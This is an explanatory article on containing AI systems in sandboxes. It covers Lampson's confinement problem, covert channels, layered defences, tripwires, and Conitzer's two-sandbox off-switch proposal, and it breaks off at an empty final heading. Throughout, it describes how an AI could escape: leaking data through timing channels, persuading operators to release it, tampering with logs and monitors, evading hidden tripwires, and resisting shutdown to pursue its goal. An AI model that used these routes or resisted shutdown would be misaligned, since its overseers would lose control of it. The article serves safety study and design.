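# Nested sandboxes for containing AI systems: what the inner sandbox must let through

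## What a sandbox is and why it needs openings

In computer security, a sandbox is a computing environment that limits what the program inside it can read, change or reach. People use sandboxes to run code they have no reason to trust, such as a script embedded in a web page or a file that may carry a virus. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as an environment that keeps potentially malicious software from "accessing any system resources except those for which the software is authorized". A sandbox needs this exception because a program with no authorized resources cannot do anything useful.

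Developers now put AI systems in sandboxes too. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a command line, a browser or files. It runs code that nobody has checked, and the web pages and documents it reads may contain instructions that an attacker planted (prompt injection). Developers also test what a model can do or tends to do. They usually run these tests, called evaluations, in a sandbox before release.

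An agent that can reach nothing outside its sandbox cannot install software, look anything up or hand over its results. But each opening that allows these things also gives the agent a way to affect people or systems outside. The usual response is to keep the openings few and well guarded. In 2026, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposed a more unusual design, in which a deliberately weak inner sandbox leads to an off switch and a stronger sandbox surrounds it.

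### Files, network, processes, credentials

Limits on files confine an agent to certain folders, often a single project folder. Limits on the network stop it from contacting other computers, or let it contact only those on an allowlist. *Beyond permission prompts*, which describes the sandbox that the AI company Anthropic built for its coding agent Claude Code, explains why neither limit gives much protection alone. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's secret keys, and an agent free to change any file could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

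A process is a running program. The limits have to cover the agent and every process it starts. Otherwise, the agent could write and run a script that does what the agent itself is forbidden to do.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a service who is making a request. Designers increasingly keep them out of the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, a relay program outside the sandbox checks each request the agent makes to the code-hosting site GitHub before attaching the real token. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security framework for agents, formalizes the same idea as a permission that lets the agent refer to a credential but not read it.

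### Containers, virtual machines and disconnected computers

The strength of these limits depends on what enforces them, in particular the kernel, the core of an operating system, which handles memory, files and devices for every program on the machine. A container gives each application its own view of the operating system. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that the container holds only the application and its libraries, and the host machine's kernel supplies everything else. That makes containers quick to start and easy to move. But because they share a kernel, a kernel bug in one container affects all of them, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026).

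A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program that takes over this kernel controls only the simulated computer, and must also break the software running the simulation to reach the real one. Many cloud providers run untrusted code this way (Prasakis 2026, *SideKernel*). Other designs fall in between, such as gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host's kernel.

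Lu and colleagues counted 37 published vulnerabilities over ten years for Docker, the best-known container system, five of them in the most severe band, compared with one for gVisor-type containers. The counts are a rough guide at best, since Docker is so widely used that many more people look for faults in it, but they are consistent with the architecture. An agent in a virtual machine can still work on the host's files if the host shares a folder with it. Prasakis built a tool that runs a coding agent this way, sharing the user's current folder. The agent can read, edit or destroy anything in that folder, a risk Prasakis lists and accepts. Lu and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they say that the hardware boundary around a virtual machine prevents agents from doing tasks that involve the host.

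Virtual machines have bugs as well. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) cite two vulnerabilities from 2015 that let a program inside a virtual machine attack the host. They ask how developers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI roughly as able as a person at most mental tasks.

The most drastic form of separation is an air gap, in which a computer has no wired or wireless connection to any other. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes moving data in or out by copying it to a removable device, such as a USB drive, and carrying it across. Babcock and colleagues doubt that this is as simple as it sounds, because developers may add connections to get around technical problems, and a program could in principle signal to an observer through the radio noise that its computation gives off. An air gap also doesn't protect the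 test itself. An AI that can tamper with the log files, the monitoring software or the hardware may mislead the people studying it without sending anything over a network. Those people still have to read the AI's results, so even a disconnected computer has an opening.

### The confinement problem

The difficulty is much older than AI agents. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers two programs on a shared computer. One program, the customer, gives data to the other, a service owned by someone else, to work on. The customer's user wants the work done without the owner learning the data. The confinement problem is how to constrain the service so that it cannot pass the data on. Lampson separated this from the problem of a service that does its job badly. Unlike bad work, which produces wrong outputs, a leak generally leaves no sign.

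The rule of total isolation, that "a confined program shall make no calls on any other program", is sufficient for confinement. Lampson calls it "quite impractical" because the other programs include the operating system. A service that may not call the operating system can hardly read a file, and even the automatic calls that share out memory and processor time can carry a signal.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks by channel, the path by which information gets out. Some leaks use storage: the service writes the data to a file that its owner can open later. Others abuse legitimate channels. In Lampson's example, the owner must receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the service can encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount. Covert channels are those that nobody meant to carry information. A service might alternate between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, so that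 the whole computer speeds up and slows down in a pattern. Another program on the same machine can detect the pattern by timing its own work. The channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code makes it reliable as long as the service affects the machine at all.

Ordinary restrictions don't stop this last kind of leak. The service in the example opens no forbidden file and sends no message, so it passes a permissions check.

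Lampson proposed letting the customer determine whatever goes into such channels. The customer could compute the bill from a published price list, and the service could only accept or refuse the job. For covert channels, the operating system would have to enforce a fixed pattern by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. This may use a lot of computing resources. For customers willing to accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting how much information a channel can carry, which would use less. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex system.

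Lampson also held that if a confined program calls another program that is not trusted, the second program must be confined as well. By this rule, a helper that runs outside one of today's sandboxes and answers requests from inside must be either trusted or confined, however simple its task.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting how much information can leak need not limit the harm. An ordinary program has no reason to leak one part of a record rather than another. A program that reasons about consequences can pick the most damaging fact, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis, which takes only one bit to send. The argument requires a receiver who already understands what the bit refers to, and Schroeder de Witt grants that the older reasoning, that a smaller leak does less harm, holds where the harm is spread over many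 bits of a record. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it, but it seems right about what a capacity limit guarantees. Lampson was also concerned only with data getting out, whereas an agent can use an opening to act, for example by deleting a file or sending a command to another machine.

The modern equivalent of the bill is what an agent needs access to in order to program. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining agents on Linux, lists services that run AI models, software package registries and documentation servers. A sandbox has to allow traffic to all of these while stopping the agent from sending data to an attacker. Removing the openings reduces the risk but also makes the agent less useful. In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, engineers describe a mode in which the company's model Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, with no access to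 the user's files and no workspace that outlasts the session. They write that the possible damage is minimal, "but so is the ceiling on what Claude can do".

### Light, medium and heavy containment

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) sorts containment measures by how much they burden the people who work with the AI, to answer how much usefulness developers should give up.

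Heavy containment uses restrictions that designers have strong theoretical reason to think even a superintelligent AI could not get around. Developers could limit the AI's output to a small number of yes/no answers, shuffled before anyone sees them. They could run the AI under homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting them, or put the data centre somewhere very inaccessible. Babcock and colleagues expect few teams to accept such severe handicaps. In a race between developers, they expect almost none to, because any team that did would fall behind.

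Light containment, by the 2016 paper's standard, takes about as much trouble as adopting a new software library. It includes virtual machines, network firewalls and software sandboxes. Babcock and colleagues thought it unlikely to hold a superintelligent AI. They recommended it especially for groups that did not yet have an AGI and wanted to be sure one would not escape before they noticed their breakthrough.

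Medium containment slows the work noticeably but keeps its cost within the same order of magnitude. Developers might stop the AI from accumulating knowledge about its researchers across runs, add redundant outside supervision and test it with drills, buy specialised hardware, or simulate the processor one instruction at a time. Babcock and colleagues expected responsible teams to go this far once they realised their system might be approaching human level.

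On this scale, the virtual machines and allowlists commonly used around today's coding agents count as light containment, which the guidelines recommended for people who did not yet have much to contain.

The scale also applies to the information the AI receives. An AI trying to escape can use manuals for the software it runs on, or books on psychology and negotiation, and the guidelines classify these as sensitive. The light measure is to avoid supplying such material. A medium one is to let the AI interact only with a virtual world that holds few clues about the real one. These limits conflict with another aim of safety research, because an AI needs information about people to learn what they value.

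Babcock and colleagues worried about the researchers at least as much as about the AI. A container might be secure but unusable. They thought it would be worse if it were usable only up to a point, after which a researcher "would break something security-critical to work around a limitation". They expected these problems to come from containers that do not work with the tools researchers already use and from "overly obnoxious configuration".

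A small survey suggests that they were right about the friction. Prasakis questioned 80 people, of whom 68 used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 currently ran their agent in a sandbox, 7 had done so and stopped, and 35 never had. Among the 33 who had used a sandbox, 8 complained of trouble with networking, 8 of having to set up all their tools again, and 7 of difficulty in sharing files. Networking and file sharing both require openings in the sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a start-up community and a university course, and treats the results as anecdotal. A third of the sample worked in security, so the survey probably overstates how common sandboxes are. Most of those who had never used a sandbox had never considered it, which leaves an agent as unconfined as the sabotage that Babcock and colleagues feared would.

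### Layers and shared weaknesses

Designers put one barrier inside another because any single barrier may have a flaw. Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product they looked at had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They therefore proposed defence in depth, which means several layers arranged so that the AI can attack an outer layer only after all the inner ones have failed. For example, if an agent runs in a container inside a virtual machine behind a firewall, it cannot probe the virtual machine for faults while the container holds. Babcock and colleagues advised developers to combine different kinds of mechanism, because mechanisms of the same kind tend to have similar limitations.

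In 2016 the same authors pointed out that an AI that gains control through its legitimate outputs, for example by persuading an operator to release it, does not need to break the remaining layers one by one. They rated such routes as more critical to defend against than others because they reduce the effective depth of the whole system.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the calculation behind the case for layers. If layers fail independently, the probability that all of them miss an attack is the product of their separate probabilities of missing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two nested sandboxes fails to stop 1 escape attempt in 100. If the failures are independent, both sandboxes fail on 1 attempt in 10,000.

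Now suppose both sandboxes let the agent's requests through to the same package server, an internal service that fetches software so that the agent doesn't have to contact the internet. If every failure of either sandbox comes from a flaw in that server, the two sandboxes always fail together. The pair then fails 1 time in 100, as often as a single sandbox would.

The damage is large even when the server accounts for only some of the failures. Write *p* for the probability that a given layer fails and *c* for the probability that the shared service fails and takes both layers with it. When the service holds, each layer still fails for its own reasons with probability (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). If those other reasons are independent, then

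probability that both fail = *c* + (*p* − *c*)² / (1 − *c*).

If each layer fails 1 time in 100 (*p*) and the shared server causes a tenth of those failures (*c* = 1 in 1,000), both layers fail together about 1 time in 925. That is nearly eleven times the rate of 1 in 10,000 found by multiplying the layers' failure rates. Between May and July 2026, layered sandboxes at OpenAI failed because of a shared package server.

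The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists common-cause failures among the significant reasons why safety systems are unavailable, because a single cause can defeat redundancy. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same concern about combining AI safety techniques. Sandboxes face an additional difficulty because the same AI attacks every layer. An AI skilled enough to break the first layer is more likely than an average attacker to break the second, even if the two share no components.

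### Tripwires

The invented figures above are also for a single attempt. If an AI could try a hundred times, with the same odds each time, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting past one such sandbox and about a 1 per cent chance of getting past two independent ones. It therefore matters whether anyone notices the failed attempts.

A tripwire is a mechanism that detects a worrying act or ability and stops the AI. Babcock and colleagues call a tripwire semantic if it refers to the AI's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. They call it technical if it works without interpreting these, for example by detecting that the AI has modified itself or that code is running where it should not. Tripwires that detect misplaced code make nested sandboxes more valuable, because an AI that gets through the inner layer and sets one off loses the progress it has made. Babcock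 and colleagues would place the detectors in the outer layers, where the AI can't easily study or disable them. They also warned that developers who have seen too many false alarms may ignore a tripwire or turn it off.

The guidelines also mention fake escape paths fitted with tripwires, like the decoy computers that security researchers set up to attract intruders. An AI that takes such a path reveals that it tried to escape. A designer can also provide a real way out that the AI is allowed to take. The AI might stop work, report that a task is impossible or, as in Conitzer's proposal, reach a switch that turns it off. Without a permitted way out, an AI stuck on an impossible task can only fail or look for some other opening.

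Anyone examining an AI's sandbox can ask what its designers let through so that the AI could work, what leaked or could have leaked, and what way out, if any, the AI was allowed to take.

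## Two nested sandboxes and an off switch: Conitzer's proposal

Nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to stop people from turning it off. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, uses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example of a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Even if the machine doesn't value survival for its own sake, it can work out that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so disabling its off switch becomes part of fetching the coffee. This is a problem for developers who plan to test each new AI and shut down any that proves dangerously capable, because by the time they find out, the AI may be able to prevent the shutdown.

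Conitzer proposes making shutdown the AI's goal. The paper's title refers to a valve that opens by itself once the pressure reaches a set level, and in the proposal the AI's ability takes the place of the pressure. Under the proposal, an AI too weak to reach its off switch does the work its developers gave it, while one strong enough to be dangerous can reach the switch and uses it. The paper is a sketch without experiments. Conitzer calls this first statement of the argument "anything but watertight" and adds the nested sandboxes to try to repair it.

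### Two goals, two sandboxes and a switch

The AI's primary goal is to shut down. If it fails at that, its secondary goal is to help the people it works for. Conitzer also describes a variant in which shutting down is the AI's only goal, and the developers promise to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job. The work is then a slower way to get shut down, and the AI has to believe the promise. In both versions, an AI that cannot reach the switch by itself best serves its goals by doing the work.

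The goal would not be safe on its own. An AI could shut itself down by destroying everything around it. It could first build other powerful AIs to make sure that it had really shut down, or delay while it rearranged the world to make its plan more likely to succeed. Conitzer therefore wants the AI to shut down gracefully and quickly, with little effect on anything else. Developers can write this into the goal, but such things are hard to specify precisely, so the design also relies on the sandboxes to make the harmless way of shutting down the easiest one.

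The AI starts in the inner sandbox. The off switch lies just outside it, and the outer sandbox surrounds both. An AI that breaks out of the inner sandbox has immediate access to the switch, while everything else is still out of reach. The switch is presumably software, not a physical button, and should be extremely simple, fast and reliable. If pressing it did nothing, the AI might gather resources to press it many more times, or to check that it had pressed it at all.

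The wording of the goal matters for a similar reason. An AI that only aims to press the button might find a way to press it without shutting down, while one that only aims to shut down might ignore the button and choose a destructive way to do it. Conitzer suggests combining the two goals, so that the AI aims to press the button and thereby shut down.

The builders should make the outer sandbox as difficult and slow to break out of as they can. They also tell the AI that breaking out of it is definitely not the preferred way to shut down. But Conitzer's diagram shows a restricted interface between the AI and a person outside both sandboxes, and this interface limits how strong the outer sandbox can be. Even if the interface carries only text messages, the AI could use them to persuade that person to change the computer system around it.

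The design relies on a capable AI getting through the inner sandbox, unlike ordinary defence in depth, so the chance of an escape is not the product of the two sandboxes' failure rates. If an AI got out of the inner sandbox and ignored the switch, the only barrier left would be the outer sandbox, which the interface already passes through.

### Which abilities should open the inner sandbox

The designers should make the inner sandbox just strong enough that they would start to worry if the AI broke out. Every ability that would worry them should therefore let the AI break out quickly.

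One such worry is that the AI gains unrestricted access to the web, either directly or through a person who acts for it. The designers set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox when the AI visits it, and they tell the AI about the site. More simply, the visit could shut the AI down at once. An AI that can reach only allowlisted sites cannot make the visit, so it carries on working. If it later finds a flaw in the network filter, or talks someone into browsing for it, it can visit the website and shut down. The designers don't have to foresee how the AI will get onto the web, because any route makes the visit possible.

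This escape route does not suit an AI whose work requires it to browse freely, because the AI would visit the website before doing anything else. And if any visit counts, a stranger or a search engine that came across the page would also trigger the off switch.

Conitzer's other example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Designers might consider a sophisticated form of it dangerous because an AI could use it to manipulate the people it talks to. They could then create theory-of-mind puzzles that let the AI out of the inner sandbox when it solves them, and similar ways out for other dangerous abilities. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating those people, because otherwise the AI could gain that ability while still in the inner sandbox.

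A puzzle is a less direct test than the website. An AI that visits the website has used the kind of access that worries the designers, while solving a puzzle only suggests that the AI could manipulate someone. An AI might be good at puzzles and bad at manipulation, or the reverse.

These examples stretch the meaning of "sandbox", and Conitzer concedes that the term is not yet clear. A container or virtual machine is strong if an attacker can't find a usable flaw in it. The strength of Conitzer's inner sandbox depends on its easiest way out. That may be a software flaw, in which case an AI that reaches the switch through it has shown some ability to hack. But it could just as well be a puzzle, whose difficulty doesn't depend on the quality of the software.

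The timing of the shutdown also matters, because an AI that has the goal of shutting down but cannot yet do so may accumulate power, possibly in order to reach the switch. Conitzer therefore wants any AI capable of gaining dangerous power to shut down quickly, before it gains that power. Conitzer recommends puzzles that an AI solves either right away or never, because an AI that solved one through long effort might shut down after years of service, when people had come to depend on it.

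### Setting the strength

Suppose that a single scale measures some ability, such as understanding people. Write *w* for the level that the AI's work requires, *e* for the level at which the escape route opens, and *d* for the level at which the AI could do serious harm through the interface. The designers need

*w* < *e* < *d*.

An AI whose ability is between *w* and *e* can do the work but cannot leave the inner sandbox. An AI at *e* or above can reach the off switch. Because *e* is below *d*, an AI can reach the switch before it is capable enough to be dangerous. For some jobs, *e* cannot be set between *w* and *d*, because *w* is already as high as *d*. An AI that negotiates for a company, for instance, might need to understand people about as well as a manipulator does.

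An AI in a completely sealed sandbox could do no work, and Conitzer sees no use for such a sandbox except to test whether the AI can break out.

If the inner sandbox has an interface but is too weak (*e* is below *w*), any AI capable enough to do the work is also capable enough to leave, and it shuts down before doing anything useful. The developers lose time and computing power, but nobody is harmed. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the closest forerunner of Conitzer's paper, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) say developers should be relieved when this happens, because they have learned safely that their barriers were inadequate.

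Developers who wanted a working product might be less pleased with a shutdown, and their obvious response is to strengthen the inner sandbox slightly and restart the AI. That defeats the purpose unless they first find out why the AI was able to leave. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, Perez (2026) objects that the guarantee depends on developers stopping work on stronger AI after a shutdown.

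If the inner sandbox is too strong (*e* is above *d*), an AI whose ability lies between the two levels is dangerous but cannot reach the switch. It can still talk to people through the interface, and its secondary goal gives it a reason to keep doing so.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar difficulty with "stunting", which means limiting an AI's abilities, for example by running it on slow hardware or restricting its data. As IEET, a technology-ethics institute, summarises the argument, an AI stunted too much is just dumb software, and one stunted too little may overcome its handicaps. Conitzer's inner sandbox also can't be too strong or too weak, but a designer who is unsure should make it weaker, not stronger as with an ordinary sandbox, and accept that the AI may shut down too soon.

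Several escape routes complicate the choice because the AI needs only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of being too easy for the AI the designers want to use. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one route is too easy is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Adding escape routes to cover more dangers therefore makes it harder to get any work done. But an AI with a dangerous ability the designers overlooked may still leave by a route they built for a different one. Conitzer mentions this possibility but treats it as luck.

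### When the AI can already manipulate people

Suppose an AI in the inner sandbox has not solved the puzzles or reached the website, but can talk its users into doing what it wants. Conitzer concludes that the inner sandbox is too strong. Most security engineers would instead call this a hole in the sandbox and try to close it by filtering the messages or allowing the AI to say less.

This follows from the rule for setting the inner sandbox's strength: any ability that should worry the designers is supposed to give the AI an easy way out. Manipulating people is one such ability. If the AI can do it and is still inside, every escape route must be harder than manipulating the users, so the designers should add an easier one. Conitzer thinks the website might be enough, since an AI dangerously good at manipulating people could surely get one of them to visit a page, but admits that designers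 may not get all such judgments exactly right.

Conitzer's reading makes sense as a rule for designing the sandbox in advance. It is less useful as a warning, because if designers discover that the sandbox is too strong only when they see the AI manipulate someone, it is too late.

The website may also be too easy to reach through a person. Many users would open a page because a helpful AI asked them to, and the AI would then shut down without having shown any dangerous skill. If the designers warn users about the page, the AI has to talk someone into breaking a rule, which is closer to the ability that worries the designers. But a user on guard against that one request may still agree to others. How capable the AI must be to reach the website this way therefore depends partly on what the users know.

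Puzzles avoid this dependence on users, but they are not obviously easier than influencing people. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, compared the two skills in a game. A persuader tried to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts about them and withholding others. In the hardest version, the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts and volunteered nothing, so the persuader had to ask what it knew and valued. OpenAI's model o3 won 6 per cent of these games, no better than chance, and human persuaders won 29 per cent.

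Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people who acted out assigned preferences. Without being shown what the target knew or valued, o3 now won 51 per cent of the games and the human persuaders won 34 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In a third experiment the targets kept their own preferences, and o3 again did at least as well as the human persuaders. If the designers of an inner sandbox had used the game against the program as their puzzle, o3 would have stayed inside even though it was about as persuasive as a person.

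That doesn't make o3 a dangerous manipulator, because in the experiment with assigned preferences, people almost never made a choice that served those preferences worse than the program's choice would have. Moore and colleagues also caution that o3 may have failed against the program because it planned poorly over several steps, or because the program was so unhelpful. Still, the experiments suggest that an AI can influence people by means that a puzzle doesn't test, such as rhetoric or a large supply of facts, so designers would need to check that their puzzles are easier than manipulation.

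Other puzzles that test the same ability could open the sandbox too soon. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of beliefs to produce in fictional characters. The models could not talk to the characters and instead had to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms to control which events each one saw. A model might have to make a character falsely believe that an object was still in a certain room, and harder goals involved beliefs about another character's beliefs. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 per cent of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants.

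If the escape route used tasks at this level, GPT-5 could shut itself down almost immediately, whether or not it could manipulate anyone in a real conversation. Slater and colleagues describe their tasks as relatively simple compared with the settings in which people use AI, and they found that GPT-5's performance varied more with the setting of the story than people's did. Both research teams say they are testing the ability to plan with theory of mind, yet one test would have kept a persuasive model in the inner sandbox, while the other would release a model that may not be dangerous. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models differed as well as the tests, but they show how much the strength of the inner sandbox could depend on which puzzle its designers choose.

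The barrier's security also depends on how many tries the AI gets. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of puzzles and the designers require ten correct answers in a row. If its successes are independent, it passes about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). With twenty attempts at fresh sets of ten, it has about a 90 per cent chance of passing at least once. This is another reason to prefer Conitzer's puzzles that an AI solves right away or never, although such puzzles may be hard to find for an ability that improves gradually.

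### Reading the work only after shutdown

The danger of manipulation comes from people reading what the AI writes while it is running. In a footnote, Conitzer considers a solution in which the developers would give the AI some scientific questions, keep its sandbox entirely separate from the world while it worked, and read its answers only after shutting it down. The AI could not converse with anyone or adjust its arguments to a reader's doubts.

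Conitzer doubts that this is safe, because the AI could design the work itself to trick readers, for example by persuading them to reactivate the AI outside the sandbox.

An AI that cares only about what happens while it is running might still plant a trick in its work, even if nobody is supposed to read the work until the AI is off. Conitzer argues that the AI may think there is some chance that people are looking before they shut it down, which it cannot easily rule out from inside the sandbox. If planting the trick takes almost no effort, even a small chance of an early reader could make it worthwhile. An AI with longer-term aims would have a simpler motive, since being switched on again outside the sandbox would let it pursue them.

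Delay removes one of the AI's advantages, because a finished document cannot respond to its reader. But, as with an air-gapped computer, the developers still have to read the results. If the answer is a computer program, someone will probably want to run it, and then the AI's work can have effects without persuading anyone. Delay also makes the AI less useful, because it cannot ask what a question meant or learn that its first answer missed the point.

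### Announced escape routes and hidden tripwires

Conitzer regards the proposal as a type of tripwire, but the more familiar kind depends on secrecy. In Bostrom's version, developers test the AI without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary, according to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*. The tests could cover the AI's behaviour, abilities or the content of its internal processing.

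Babcock and colleagues also want to hide the tripwires from the AI, since an AI trying to keep running might bypass them or remove them from itself. They propose security boundaries within the containment system that would prevent the AI from disabling its tripwires or learning what they are. They would like to keep a tripwire that monitors the AI's thoughts out of the memory the AI can read. The fake escape paths they mention also depend on deceiving the AI, since it will not take a path it recognises as a trap.

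In Conitzer's proposal, the designers tell the AI everything it needs to know about the way out, including the website, the puzzles and the switch. They can do this because the AI's goal is to set off the tripwire, which makes it, in Conitzer's words, a "willing—indeed eager—participant". Developers who rely on hidden tripwires may not know what to look for, especially if the AI is trying to avoid detection. When the escape route is announced, the AI itself looks for a way to the switch, and the more capable it is, the more likely it is to find one. Conitzer says the approach combines control over what an AI can do with control over what it aims for.

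A tripwire disguised as an escape path detects attempts to escape, but when an AI presses Conitzer's switch, its developers learn only that it was able to reach the switch, because they had asked it to press it.

An AI that doesn't set off a hidden tripwire may be harmless, or it may have noticed the tripwire. Likewise, an AI that doesn't press Conitzer's switch may be too weak to reach it, or it may be strong enough but lack the goal its developers tried to give it. The developers can't distinguish these last two cases from outside, and the second is the one they most need to detect.

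A hidden tripwire in the outer sandbox, where Babcock and colleagues would put their detectors anyway, could separate some of these cases. An AI that left the inner sandbox and went past the switch would trigger the tripwire. But developers who use both methods have to be careful about decoys, because the announced escape route works only if the AI believes the switch is real. An AI that knows its developers plant fake ways out has a reason to doubt that.

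## What the two-sandbox proposal has to assume

Conitzer also presents an informal theorem that, under four assumptions, the design guarantees people will never create a dangerous AI. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and offers the theorem mainly to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof.

### The informal theorem

The theorem represents each AI by its capabilities vector, a list of scores with one score for each ability. One vector is lower than another if every score in it is lower. A vector is dangerous if an AI with those scores could break out of the outer sandbox, manipulate people, release more AIs into the world or do anything else that would be dangerous. Conitzer assumes that below every dangerous vector there is a lower one (call it the exit level) for which four things are true:

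1. Any AI at or above the exit level can break out of the inner sandbox.
2. At some point people try out an AI whose scores lie between the exit level and the dangerous vector, and they finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
3. This AI immediately breaks out of the inner sandbox and presses the button.
4. People then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

Suppose that hacking and persuasion are the only abilities, each scored from 0 to 10. In this invented example, an AI with 8 for hacking and 6 for persuasion, written (8, 6), is dangerous, and the exit level is (5, 4). Before anyone can build the (8, 6) AI, people must test an AI in between, say (6, 5). That AI is above the exit level, so it leaves the inner sandbox at once and presses the button, and people stop building stronger AIs. The (8, 6) AI is therefore never built.

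This proof fails if developers make one large jump, such as from (3, 3) to (8, 6). They never test an AI in between, and the first AI that can reach the button is already dangerous. It may still press the button, since it has more than enough ability to leave the inner sandbox. But the developers have had no chance to test their method of giving an AI this goal on a weaker AI.

Uneven abilities cause trouble even without a jump. An AI at (9, 2) is an expert hacker but a poor persuader. It may well be dangerous, but its persuasion is too weak to meet the exit level of (5, 4), so the designers need another escape route that opens for hacking alone. The earlier test at (6, 5) also doesn't count as a test of a weaker AI, because the (9, 2) AI is worse at persuasion. Developers who had promised not to build an AI stronger than (6, 5) in both abilities could build the (9, 2) AI without breaking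 their promise.

### Foreseeing every dangerous ability

The designers can only provide an exit for an ability they have thought of. Conitzer worries that they will forget some dangerous abilities or make leaving too difficult, and leaves open who should set up the inner sandbox. Even if developers study each shutdown and deal with the ability that caused it, Conitzer thinks a dangerous ability nobody anticipated will probably emerge eventually. The same worry applies to any safety plan that relies on noticing something alarming and then shutting the AI down.

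The examples in Goldstein and Robinson's paper show the difficulty, because nearly all of them start from a danger that someone has already named. If developers fear hacking, they can lock the off switch in a safe that the AI can open only by cracking cryptographic codes. If they fear that a robot will escape from its room, they can put the switch in the next room. In a more general example, developers give the AI the goal of shutting down but also order it not to. The AI can then shut down only if it learns to disobey, and the developers don't need to predict how it will learn this. But an AI could do a lot of harm without disobeying anyone, for instance by obeying a criminal.

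Developers need a score they can trust, even for an ability that everyone has thought of. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its general index of ability. In this case the index made the models look more capable at the job than they were. A designer of an inner sandbox should worry more about the opposite error, where an AI scores below the exit level but is dangerous anyway.

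### Sudden jumps

The clearest recent candidate for a jump is in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to help them secure their software. Anthropic reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over its previous best model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as strong across the board but exceptional at computer security. Such uneven ability makes a single exit level unreliable. The company's researchers were most concerned about exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw in software. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's skill at developing them a "step-change".

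All of these descriptions come from the company that built the model. An outside review of the public evidence, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model develops exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

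Epoch AI found it less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the rise may reflect increased spending on the search. In curl, a widely audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Finding and exploiting flaws are closely related skills, but the ability to exploit them may have jumped while the ability to find them stayed close to its trend. An exit that tested only the ability to find flaws could have missed the jump.

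Other evidence points to steadier progress. Epoch AI's general index has risen linearly by about 14 points a year since September 2024, although an average over many abilities can rise smoothly even when one of them jumps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model does not break the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that its hacking ability did cross a threshold and become frightening.

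Conitzer's theorem depends mainly on how the largest step between two tested AIs compares with the gap between the exit level and the dangerous level. Whether seven months counts as a break in the trend matters less. Suppose an ability normally improves by one point a month, developers test a new AI every three months, the exit level is 50, and the dangerous level is 55. Steps of three points can't skip a gap of five, so at least one AI will land inside it. But an AI seven months ahead of the trend could be ten points above the last one tested, and could skip the gap. To rule that out, the designers would have to set the exit level below 45, where an AI may not yet be able to do the work they want.

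Developers can also take smaller steps. Epoch AI distinguishes the version of Mythos Preview that outside organisations received from an earlier version, saved during development, whose hacking ability was very close to GPT-5.5's. Anthropic therefore had an intermediate version, even though the public saw one large step. A developer who stopped to test such versions would be much less likely to miss the gap.

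That only helps if the developer finishes each evaluation before going on. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let staff use the model more widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only during that later use. Conitzer's test can be quicker, because an AI that presses the button right away gives its developers an answer within minutes, whereas a search for bad behaviour has no natural end. If the AI doesn't press the button, though, the developers still have to search.

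### Making an AI want to shut down

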